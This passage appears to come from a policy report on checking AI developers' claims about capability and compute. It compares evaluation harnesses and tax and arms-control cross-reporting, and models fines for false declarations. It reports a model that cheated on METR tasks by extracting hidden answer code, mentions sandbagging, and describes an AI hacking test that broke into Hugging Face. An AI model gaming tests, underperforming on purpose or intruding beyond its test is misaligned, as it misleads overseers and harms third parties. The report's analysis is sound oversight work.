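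OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness then in use discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize's test of Astra suggests that OpenAI was right about how much the settings matter.

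Neither of Astra's scores is false. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, because every model plays under the same conditions. The adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers get. A regulator that wants to know what the model can do at all should use the higher score.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9% as a headline result. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including TNW itself, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. That comparison makes Astra look about 13 times as good as Sol, but when both used the Standard harness, Astra scored eight times as much.

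### One set of attempts, 11 hours and 270 hours

The scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks, for example by extracting hidden code that showed the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore gave three estimates from the same attempts:

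| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that Sol, at 11.3 hours, is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

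METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Its usual rule makes sense for a customer, who wants a working program rather than a trick that passes the test. But finding a flaw in a test takes some skill, which a safety regulator might care about. Reporting the numbers of honest successes, cheating attempts and other failures separately would let each reader apply their own rule.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so its conclusion is not fully independent of OpenAI. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR, to its credit, disclosed this arrangement, and it says that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions. Even so, agreement between METR and OpenAI is weaker evidence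 than agreement between OpenAI and a tester that can publish freely.

### What a comparable report has to state

Several less dramatic testing choices also change scores. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on building computer games. The model completed 18 of 47 tasks with a full set of tools and 6 to 9 with restricted tools, and it did better when it could take more turns. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's maths scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that its developer recommends.

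The number of attempts can produce enormous gaps. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task, a tester that gives it one attempt will report about 30%. A tester that gives it eight independent attempts and counts any success will report

1 − 0.7^8 ≈ 94%.

Choosing or combining answers without knowing which is right usually helps less. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model scores 44.9% on a very hard exam with tools, and 51.0% when it runs eight attempts and combines them into one answer. It also reached 51.3% when Moonshot let it browse Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data that may contain the answers. Access to that one site therefore raised the score about as much as seven extra attempts did. Moonshot blocked the site for its official score.

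Two parties can report different capabilities for the same model because one tested it with safeguards on and the other with them off. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that when the US and UK governments tested Kimi K3, they ran the American models in the comparison with system-level safeguards off, though customers get them with the safeguards on. Turning safeguards off is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but a deployer that repeats the test may find that the model refuses.

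A report that another party can check therefore needs at least these entries:

| Entry | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact release, number format, reasoning effort, and which safeguards were on |
| Tools and harness | The software around the model, its prompts, what it could access, and what it remembered between steps |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, steps, time or money for each task |
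| Attempts | How many for each task, and whether the score is an average, a best result or a combined answer |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success, and how many attempts involved cheating |
| Task set | Which tasks, how many, and whether they were public before the model's training |

This is a reasonable amount of paperwork. *RealSWE* (2026) tested seven models on coding tasks with one simple harness, a limit of 100 steps and no cost limit. It ran each condition three times, reported the mean and the spread, and listed the exact model versions, hosts and settings.

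### A government institute and two developers

In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on several benchmarks for which Moonshot had published its own scores. On SWE-bench Verified, where models try to fix real software bugs, Moonshot reported 71.3% and CAISI got 56.2%. A regulator who saw only those two numbers might well suspect Moonshot of exaggerating.

However, CAISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-5, and Moonshot AI had collected published scores for that model:

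| Benchmark | Model | Published score | CAISI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 56.2% | −15.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | GPT-5 | 74.9% | 63.0% | −11.9 |
| GPQA (science) | Kimi K2 Thinking | 84.5% | 83.8% | −0.7 |
| GPQA (science) | GPT-5 | 85.7% | 86.9% | +1.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Kimi K2 Thinking | 84.6% | 89.3% | +4.7 |
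| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | GPT-5 | 87.1% | 89.8% | +2.7 |

CAISI's coding score for GPT-5 was also about 12 points below the published one. So only about 3 points of Kimi's gap are specific to Kimi, and sampling error could easily explain them. On MMLU-Pro, CAISI gave Kimi a higher score than Moonshot did, which is the opposite of what exaggeration would produce.

CAISI acknowledges that its coding scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, harness and token budget. Moonshot used its own harness, with a system prompt rewritten to suit the tasks. The two testers may also have used slightly different task sets, since CAISI describes a set of 489 problems and the full benchmark has 500. Even if Kimi had solved all 11 missing problems, its score would have risen only from 56.2% to about 57.2%.

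The comparison with GPT-5 is useful in many other cases. If a tester reports a low result for one developer's model, the regulator should check whether the tester's results for other developers' models are equally low.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 90.1% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. When CAISI tested the model in April 2026, it got 74% and 90%. CAISI reproduced the GPQA result to rule out faults in its copy of the model or its settings. That was a good precaution, but a question-and-answer test can't show whether the harness for coding tasks works equally well.

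The larger disagreement was over benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported. DeepSeek's figures showed V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's showed it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44%, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

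Both sets of figures can be accurate. DeepSeek chose which results to publish, while CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results. A regulator that compared only the benchmarks on both lists would miss most of the disagreement. Regulators should therefore specify the tests in advance. CAISI isn't neutral either, since it belongs to the US government and was comparing Chinese models with American ones. DeepSeek can't rerun PortBench to challenge the result, because the tasks must stay secret to keep developers from training on them. A second institute with access to the tasks would help check the result.

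### Who would notice a false claim?

A developer overclaims to win customers, who are well placed to notice. A deployer that bought a model to sort insurance claims soon finds out if the model can't do the job, and has good reason to complain. But the deployer may be using a weaker set-up than the developer did. Moonshot warns that conversations on its website may not match its published scores, because the site gives the model fewer tools and steps. The deployer needs to test the model with the developer's set-up before accusing the developer of overclaiming.

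Underclaiming is harder to catch than overclaiming, because few customers complain that a product does more than the seller promised. A developer might understate what its model can do so that it can skip safety tests or avoid safeguards.

| Party | Could notice a claim that is too high | Could notice a claim that is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Yes, when the model fails at its work | Sometimes, but has little reason to report it |
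| Downstream modifier | Yes | Yes, if a little further training brings out the ability |
| Host | From customers' complaints | From its logs, if it keeps and reads them |
| Competitor | Yes, and has a motive to say so | Yes, but its motive calls for caution |
| Independent evaluator | Yes, if it matches the set-up | Yes, especially with safeguards off |
| Victim of an attack | No | Yes, after the harm |

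None of them can test a model that its developer uses only inside the company, unless the developer gives them access.

The two kinds of false claim also need different evidence. One well-documented success disproves a statement that a model can't do something. Failures prove much less, because the tester may have used poor prompts or tools. *Training Compute Thresholds* also warns about "sandbagging", in which a developer trains or prompts a model to do badly on a test. Even with good prompts and tools and no sandbagging, a model that fails all 50 attempts could still have a success rate of nearly 6%. At that rate, another 50 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

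A developer can also leave a capability out of its report. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but published no results for hacking ability or safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release. This didn't contradict Z.ai, which had made no claim about hacking. To catch underclaiming, regulators have to require an answer on each dangerous capability, even if the answer is "not tested".

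### Can a model's ability reveal hidden compute?

More training compute generally produces a more capable model, so a regulator could try to infer a model's compute from its test scores. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests doing this, perhaps as a spot check on models that developers declare to be clearly below the legal threshold. The regulator would not need any of the developer's own figures, unlike in the study's other idea of asking developers for two estimates.

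The difficulty is that training methods and data keep improving, so each year a developer needs less compute to reach the same ability. If an older model with training compute F reached a certain ability, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that matches it t years later needs about

F / g^t.

Published values of g vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about 3 by Ho and colleagues, which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 16 to 60 and includes training after pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central value of 6, with a range of 1 to 50.

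Take an older model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a new one that equals it on every test:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Implied compute after one year | Implied compute after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 times | 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 16 times | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 60 times | 1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP |

After one year the highest figure is 20 times the lowest, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between them. After two years the highest is 400 times the lowest. After one year, a developer that had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP could declare a tenth of that, and its model's ability would still be consistent with the declaration.

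The table also assumes that the regulator can measure ability exactly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines scores from many tests into one capability score, C, and relates it to training compute by

C = k ln F + b,

where b represents the quality of the training methods and k shows how much extra compute helps. Its average value for k is 0.168. The ten best models in its data were within about 0.2 points of each other, but with the same methods, a difference of 0.2 corresponds to e^(0.2/0.168), or about 3.3 times as much compute. A change of harness could easily move a model's score that far.

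No single value of g applies to every developer, either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend strongly on the amount of compute, so a rate that fits the largest models may be wrong for smaller ones. This complicates spot checks on models below the threshold. Distillation complicates them further because it gives a small model some of a larger one's ability with very little compute. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

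The method might still catch a declaration that is far too low, or help a regulator decide which developers to ask for chip records. It should work best on two models that one company trained at about the same time with the same methods, since g then hardly matters. But the regulator would have to know one model's compute from another source.

### Incident reports from the people affected

Sometimes the best evidence about a model's abilities comes from an organisation that never agreed to test it. In July 2026, an AI system using OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of the system's hacking ability. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in five days before OpenAI traced it to one of its own tests. Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety work and now runs an AI company, uses the case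 to argue that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind their capabilities.

During those five days, OpenAI could have honestly reported that it knew of no such incident. Hugging Face's record of the break-in didn't depend on anything OpenAI had told it. That independence matters for legal deadlines such as New York's 72 hours, which will start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that is slow to recognise that its own model was responsible gets more time, but a report from the victim could prompt the regulator to question the developer sooner.

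A real break-in is evidence of capability that is hard to dismiss as a quirk of the harness. It sets a minimum for what the model and its tools can do, but doesn't show how many attempts failed. The victim may also exaggerate the attacker's skill to excuse its own weak security, so the regulator should ask for the logs as well as the victim's description.

The victim usually can't tell which model attacked it, or whether a model was involved at all. The developer has logs of what its systems were doing at the time. A regulator could send the time and network details of each unexplained intrusion to every developer that runs hacking tests, and require each one to check its logs and reply.

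## What happened when tax offices and inspectors compared both sides' reports?

People cheat very little on income that someone else also reports to the tax office, and much more on items that only they report. In Ecuador, firms that had to correct one line of their tax returns offset the correction on another. In arms control, the two sides' reports don't match for about 70% of the larger declared transfers of certain chemicals, but often for innocent reasons.

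### Denmark: income with and without a second report

Henrik Kleven and four co-authors studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (2011). Auditors thoroughly checked a random half and left the other half alone. The audits found evasion close to zero on income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported. The working-paper version gives evasion rates of 0.3% for this income and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported.

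Overall evasion was low because third parties reported 95% of all income. Weighting the evasion rates for income with and without third-party reports by their shares of income gives an overall rate of about 2.1%. Nearly nine-tenths of that evasion comes from the 5% of income that no third party reported.

NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* attributes rich countries' low tax evasion more to second reports of income than to taxpayers' morals. That is plausible, but the experiment randomly selected whom to audit, not which income had a second report. Wages and self-employment income differ in other ways too.

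An employer knows what it paid in wages and usually wants to declare them because they reduce its taxable profit. A cloud company knows how many chip-hours it sold, but it gains nothing by telling an AI regulator. Third-party reports would also be less complete than in Denmark, because some developers own their data centres.

### Chile: when the buyer wants a receipt

Value-added tax (VAT) gives two companies opposite reasons to misreport the same sale. In Chile, where the rate is 19%, a sawmill that sells a furniture maker timber for 1 million pesos owes 190,000 pesos in tax, and the furniture maker deducts the same amount from its own tax bill. The sawmill would save tax by declaring a smaller sale, and the furniture maker by declaring a larger one. The furniture maker therefore insists on a receipt, and the tax authority stamps and numbers receipts in advance so that it can spot a missing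 one. But a family that buys a table cannot deduct the tax, so it has no reason to ask for a receipt.

In *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) tested whether these records reduce evasion. Audits usually can't show how much a shop sold without receipts, so she looked at how firms reacted to the threat of an audit. The tax authority sent a warning letter to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, and she compared them with about 306,600 that got no letter. The median VAT payment rose by 7.6%. Letters about tax morale or the authority's website had little or no effect, which suggests that firms were reacting to the threat and not just to getting a letter.

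Among firms that sold to both businesses and consumers, the letter changed the share declaring more than in the same month a year earlier:

| Item on the tax return | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sales to consumers | +1.33 |
| Sales to other firms | +0.12 (not statistically significant) |
| Purchases | +0.16 (not statistically significant) |

Firms corrected the sales that no other company had a record of, and they seem to have had much less to correct on the rest. They could also have responded this way because they assumed the letter was about retail sales, but Pomeranz found no sign of this when she interviewed firms about drafts of the letter.

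Her second experiment covered 5,600 very small firms whose returns looked suspicious. Many had reported sales below their costs month after month without going out of business. The tax authority told a random half that an audit was coming. Auditors later reached only 27% of the firms, partly because of an earthquake, and recorded the names of their suppliers and customers. The warning made a firm's suppliers about 4.3 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier. It had no significant effect on customers.

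The opposed interests explain this pattern. A firm that expects an audit wants receipts for everything it bought, so its suppliers have to declare those sales. However, these firms had worked under the same receipt system before the warning, and it hadn't stopped them from cheating. VAT is usually described as "self-enforcing", which Pomeranz calls misleading because the records deter cheating only if firms think somebody may check them. Official estimates of VAT evasion in Chile since 1990 range from 12% to 27%.

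A cloud company wants to bill for more hours and a developer wants to pay for fewer, but they don't necessarily disagree about what to tell a regulator. In Chile, firms use the same receipt for billing and tax reporting, so a firm can't alter it to suit its tax report without affecting its trading partner's tax. An AI regulator would come closer to Chile's system by matching the two companies' invoices than by asking each for a separate declaration. It could also require numbered invoices, as Chile does, to make missing ones easier to notice.

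### Ecuador: matching revenue but not costs

In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices asking firms to correct their returns because their declared revenue was lower than the total in other parties' records, such as their customers' purchase reports and credit card data. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that only 11% to 19% of the firms did so, depending on the round of notices.

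The authority emailed the notice because hand delivery was expensive, and some firms never got it. The authority could prosecute a firm for ignoring the notice only if it had delivered a written copy by hand. The size of the discrepancy made almost no difference to whether a firm responded.

The first round of notices, about 2008 returns, told firms that there was a discrepancy but not how large it was. The later rounds gave the authority's figure:

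| Response | No figure given (2008 returns) | Figure given (2009 and 2010 returns) |
|---|---|---|
| Amended returns that matched the authority's figure exactly | 6% | 35–39% |
| Revenue added per dollar of discrepancy | $0.36 | $0.93 |
| Costs added per dollar of added revenue | $0.94 | $0.99–1.03 |

The last two rows cover only firms that raised their declared revenue. Across all three rounds, these firms declared 96 cents of extra costs for every extra dollar of revenue.

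At those rates, a firm that learned of a $100,000 discrepancy would add about $93,000 of revenue and $89,000 of costs. Its taxable profit would rise by less than $4,000. Ecuadorian firms share 15% of their profit with employees and pay 25% tax on the rest, so the tax office would collect about $800. It would collect about $21,000 if the firm added the full $100,000 to its revenue and nothing to its costs.

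Carrillo and colleagues doubt that many firms had simply forgotten to declare both some sales and the related costs. More than a quarter of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue at all, and over half of the notices concerned gaps of more than $50,000. Firms also tended to add costs that were hard to check, most often under "Other Administrative Costs".

Some of the added costs may still have been real. The tax authority looked for unusually low profit rates when it chose firms to audit, so a firm could attract less attention by hiding both sales and costs. In 26% of all returns, declared costs were lower than suppliers and customs had reported. The authority couldn't tell real costs from invented ones without a full audit, which matching was supposed to make unnecessary.

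The same thing could easily happen with chip-hours. Suppose a developer was invoiced for 7 million hours and used them all for its final training run, but declared only 4.4 million. If the regulator pointed out the gap, the developer could add 2.6 million hours of "experiments". Its total would then match the invoices, but the declared compute that counts towards the legal threshold wouldn't change. The provider usually can't say what each job was for, so "experiments" would be hard to check, much like "Other Administrative Costs".

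A regulator could make this harder by asking for an itemised account before revealing the invoice total. Firms in Ecuador that didn't know the authority's figure usually guessed too low, so the authority could see that their corrected returns were still wrong. The rounds aren't cleanly comparable, though, because the authority also changed how it selected firms after the first round.

Capability reports have the same weakness. If a regulator checks only coding scores, a developer can still understate its model's other skills.

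### Chemicals: 567 mismatches in a year

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to declare their imports and exports of listed chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, compares the exporter's figure with the importer's. Schedule 1 covers the chemicals most closely tied to weapons, while those in Schedules 2 and 3 have more industrial uses.

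For 2023, the OPCW (2025) reported that both countries declared 28 of the 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, but 567 of the 807 Schedule 2 and 3 transfers above the reporting threshold (70%) had discrepancies. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives 581 of 817 (71%) for 2019 and describes the rate as consistent with earlier years, so decades of comparing countries' reports have apparently not made them agree more often.

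The OPCW doesn't count small differences between the two sides' figures. For a Schedule 3 chemical, the figures must differ by more than 30 tonnes to count. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the threshold ranges from 1 kilogram to 1 tonne.

The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) explains how honest reports can still end up so far apart. Several of the causes have likely counterparts in AI:

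| Innocent cause in chemical trade | Possible counterpart in compute reports |
|---|---|
| "1,500 tonnes" means 1.5 tonnes in some countries and 1,500 in others | One company counts chips and the other counts servers with eight chips each |
| A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January | The provider reports hours as it bills them, and the developer reports them when training ends |
| One country declares the weight of a whole mixture, the other only the listed chemical in it | One company counts all of a model's parameters, the other only the active ones |
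| The exporter names a country that the goods only passed through | The provider names a reseller as its customer instead of the developer |
| Countries apply different reporting thresholds | Companies leave out different small jobs |

Different thresholds can produce a discrepancy even when both sides' arithmetic is correct. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporting country counts mixtures that contain more than 10% of a chemical, and the importing country counts only those above 30%, so the exporter declares 25.8 tonnes and the importer declares 21 tonnes for the same trade. Differences in how countries applied the reporting rules were the most common cause they identified for the 2015 discrepancies (OPCW, 2017).

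Because so many mismatches have innocent causes, one that conceals something illegal is hard to find. If, hypothetically, 5 of the 567 concealed something illegal, an inspector who picked one at random would have less than a 1% chance of picking one of those 5. A country can also check its records, find no error and stand by its figure, which leaves the mismatch unexplained.

Schedule 1 probably works better because countries notify the OPCW of each transfer individually. For Schedules 2 and 3, they add up a year's trade in each chemical with each partner, so when two countries' totals differ, neither total shows which shipment caused the mismatch. Having only 29 transfers to track must also help. Very large training runs are probably rare enough for a regulator to track individually too, using one reference number for each run that both the developer and the provider include in their reports.

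Trade records don't show what a country makes for itself, though. The OPCW spent ten years questioning gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. In response, Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and six chemical warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised were still open. The OPCW came to expect full answers only after the government fell that December. Developers that train models in their own data centres present a similar problem.

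### Nuclear material: two measurements and a stocktake

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check nuclear material more closely because both sides can measure it. Under its standard safeguards agreements, countries divide their nuclear sites into accounting areas and report each batch that enters or leaves one. When a batch moves, the IAEA pairs the shipper's report with the receiver's. The receiver measures what arrived rather than just copying the shipper's figure.

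Suppose the shipper reports 100.0 kilograms of uranium and the receiver measures 99.7. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.1 kilograms, the difference between them has a standard error of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. The 0.3-kilogram gap is about 2.1 standard errors, which is large enough to ask about but could still be due to chance.

A receiver could report the batch correctly and then divert some of it. The IAEA therefore also compares each site's records with a physical stocktake:

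Missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The result should be zero, apart from measurement error and small losses. This second check closes the loophole that firms used in Ecuador. A firm can invent administrative costs, but a site that claims to have 50 kilograms of uranium in storage has to show it to an inspector.

The IAEA compares more than shippers' and receivers' reports. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviewed 24 of the agency's tools and suggested AI counterparts. She credits the agency's success to comparing three kinds of information: what a country reports, what the IAEA collects itself (mostly through inspections), and other information such as news, scientific papers and what countries report about each other.

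Her paper discusses three of the tools in detail:

| IAEA tool | Suggested AI counterpart | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Public collection of company announcements, research, patents and chip shipping records | High |
| Voluntary reporting | Extra disclosures by developers, such as summaries of compute use | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

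The hardware list would be the most useful of the three for checking compute, but Krawec rates it lowest because it needs a central body with the power to demand the list. The public database is easy to build, but news articles often just repeat a company's own figures. Chip shipping records would be better because they come from other companies. The ratings are her judgements, and the paper doesn't measure how often the IAEA's comparisons have exposed a false declaration.

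### Where the comparison with AI fails

Chip-hours are the AI quantity most like uranium, since two companies can count them in the same unit. An inspector who doubts a uranium report can weigh the material again later, as long as it is still there. A regulator can count the chips but can't recount the hours, because a training run leaves only records.

Models themselves are even less like nuclear material, because copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Uranium that leaves one site must either arrive at another or go missing, but a stocktake of models would show nothing missing after somebody took a copy.

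Capability has no equivalent of weight. Two good scales should give nearly the same weight for the same batch of uranium, but a model's score depends on the test set-up, as GPT-6 Astra's puzzle results showed. Even if two parties agree on the tasks and the set-up, a developer that knows the test can train its model to do well or badly on it, whereas the owner of the uranium can't make it heavier by learning which scale the inspector will use.

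The features that helped or hurt in tax and arms control are unevenly spread across the facts an AI regulator might want to match:

| Fact | Common unit? | Opposed interests? | Shared reference number? | Where misreporting could move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chip-hours | Yes, for each type of chip | Over the bill | Invoice or job number | What the hours were for |
| Training compute | Only after both companies agree on what counts | Not usually | None unless a regulator assigns one | Utilisation and excluded work |
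| Usage of a hosted model | Yes, requests or tokens | Over the bill | Request number in the host's log | Copies that a company runs itself |
| Test scores | Only with the same tasks and set-up | Sometimes, if a customer is disappointed | Model version and task number | Skills that nobody tests |
| Incidents | No | Often, because each side may blame the other | Time and network address | Incidents that only the developer knows about |

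## What rule and what penalty would make honest reports the best choice?

A company does best by reporting honestly when the expected fine for a false report exceeds what the false report would earn it. How the regulator responds to a mismatch matters as much as the size of the fine. If it fines both companies just because their reports differ, an honest company can be fined for the other's lie, so it has a good reason to repeat the false figure. It works better to audit after a mismatch, fine only the company whose report was false, and reward a company that correctly contradicted it.

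### A small reporting game

Suppose a developer's training run used v FLOP, which is above a legal threshold. The developer reports one figure to the regulator, and its compute provider reports another from its own records. If the larger figure is more than k times the smaller one, the reports don't match, so k is the tolerance. Four more numbers decide whether lying pays:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
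|---|---|---|
| G | What the developer gains by declaring a figure below the threshold, such as skipped safety tests and an earlier launch | €50 million |
| p | Chance that the false report causes a mismatch | 0.6 |
| a | Chance that an audit then proves the report false | 0.5 |
| F | The fine | To be worked out |

The values are invented. The chance of a mismatch is below 1 because the provider's estimate is rough and moderate lies fall within the tolerance. The chance of proof is lower still, because a developer can call its extra chip-hours "experiments" and the auditors may be unable to disprove this. We assume for now that the provider gains nothing from the lie.

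### Four responses to a mismatch

The simplest response is to fine both companies whenever their reports differ. If a lie always causes a mismatch and the fine is €100 million, the companies end up with these amounts, in millions of euros (the developer's comes first):

| | Provider reports the true figure | Provider reports the low figure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports the true figure | 0, 0 | −100, −100 |
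| Developer reports the low figure | −50, −100 | +50, 0 |

An equilibrium is a pair of reports from which neither company would gain by changing its own report alone. Two honest reports are an equilibrium, because a developer that lied would gain €50 million but pay a €100 million fine. Two matching lies are also an equilibrium. If the provider expects the developer to file the low figure, telling the truth would cost the provider €100 million. The same is true of any other false figure they both expect, as long as the fine is larger than what either could gain by switching. The developer is €50 million better off with the shared lie than with the truth, and the provider does equally well with either.

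This rule also fines honest companies when their reports don't match. If two truthful reports fail to match 10% of the time, each company would lose an average of €10 million per report.

The regulator could instead fine the outlier, but that takes at least three reports. The third might come from a power company or a second provider, and the regulator would then fine whoever is furthest from the median. This works if most of the reports are honest and independent. If the developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a reseller copies that figure, and the cloud company correctly reports 1.8 × 10^25, the regulator will fine the cloud company. A company that knows this will try to guess what the others will report, rather than report the compute actually used.

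Under a third rule, a mismatch leads only to an audit, and the regulator fines whichever company the audit proves wrong. An honest provider can then contradict a lying developer and face nothing worse than the audit. But it gains nothing by doing so, and if it files the same low figure, there is no mismatch and no audit. The regulator can give it a reason to be honest by auditing some matching reports at random. With a 5% chance of an audit, a 50% chance that the audit proves the lie and a fine of €200 million, joining the lie would cost the provider €5 million on average. That should be enough to deter a company that gains nothing from the lie, but the developer would still gain €45 million on average.

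The last option is to reward a company whose contrary report proves right. If the reward is €10 million, a truthful provider can expect 0.6 × 0.5 × €10 million, or €3 million, from contradicting a lie. A shared lie is then no longer an equilibrium, unless the developer pays the provider more than that to stay quiet. The reward has to be smaller than the fine. Otherwise the two companies could stage a lie, have the provider expose it, and share the profit. The regulator must also fine providers that knowingly make false accusations, or some will make them in the hope that a careless auditor won't notice.

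| Rule | When is honesty an equilibrium? | Is a shared lie an equilibrium? | What happens to an honest company facing a liar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine both | When the expected fine exceeds the gain | Yes | It pays the fine |
| Fine the outlier | With three or more reports and a large enough fine | Yes | It pays if the liars outnumber it |
| Audit, then fine whoever was wrong | When p × a × F exceeds G | Yes, unless the regulator also audits matching reports | It puts up with an audit |
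| Audit, fine and reward | When p × a × F exceeds G | No, if the reward outweighs what the provider gets for lying | It may earn the reward |

### How large must the fine be?

Under either of the audit rules, a lying developer gains G and expects to pay p × a × F. Honesty is the better choice when

F > G / (p × a) = €50 million / 0.3 ≈ €167 million.

If the regulator can also take away the gain after proving the lie, the developer keeps it only 70% of the time, and the condition becomes

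F > G × (1 − p × a) / (p × a) = €35 million / 0.3 ≈ €117 million.

The chance of catching the lie makes an enormous difference:

| Chance of proving the lie (p × a) | Minimum fine if the developer keeps the gain | Minimum fine if it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €500 million | €450 million |
| 30% | €167 million | €117 million |
| 60% | €83 million | €33 million |
| 90% | €56 million | €6 million |

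The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover reaches €167 million for a developer with a turnover of about €5.6 billion, and €117 million at about €3.9 billion. The largest developers have turnovers above both levels. For a developer with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million, which can't deter a lie worth €50 million if the developer keeps the gain. If the developer loses the gain, the regulator has to prove more than 62.5% of such lies to deter them. Under the same condition, the maximum fines for repeat violations in California ($1 million) and New York ($3 million) would require the regulator to prove about 98% and 94%, treating a dollar as a euro.

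The gain from a false report is hard to take away. A regulator can make a developer run the tests it skipped, but it can't undo the months-long head start the developer got by selling its model while competitors were still testing theirs.

Some laws avoid fixed maximums by tying the fine to the money involved. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of China's export control authority, which fines companies five to ten times their turnover from an unlicensed export. A fine of five times the gain deters a lie that the regulator can prove more than 20% of the time, and a fine of ten times the gain lowers that threshold to 10%. But the value of skipping a safety test is harder to determine than turnover, which can be read off an invoice.

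A regulator also faces many possible lies, not just one. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, works out the smallest penalty that would stop a company from insuring one AI model and running a less reliable one. For each possible report, it is the largest value of

gain from the lie / chance of detecting it

among all the companies that might be tempted to file that report falsely. The most profitable lie isn't necessarily the one that sets the fine. A €50 million lie with a 30% chance of detection requires €167 million, but a €10 million lie with a 4% chance requires €250 million.

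If the chance of detection is zero, no finite fine is large enough to deter a lie. This problem arises in compute reports because some lies about the threshold fall within the 1.86 ratio allowed for honest estimates, so the checks miss them. For such lies, Chen gives the regulator three choices: improve the checks, stop accepting the report in question, or tolerate the risk.

The regulator could refuse any declaration between 5.4 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP unless the developer also hands over its detailed job records, which might work quite well. A developer above the threshold that wanted to underreport without handing over these records would have to declare less than 5.4 × 10^24, which is too low to match an accurate report from its provider. Honest developers just below the threshold would have some extra paperwork.

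Chen also shows why missing evidence shouldn't count in a company's favour. In one test, the model Kimi K2.5 produced requests that the checking software couldn't read about 36% of the time, while several other models always produced readable ones. An insurer that charges nothing for unreadable requests can end up rewarding customers for using the less reliable model. Chen proposes sending each failure to a person and charging a fee for it. A regulator that treats a missing report as "no mismatch" would create the same incentive, so a missing report should lead to an audit as well.

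### Most flags could be false alarms

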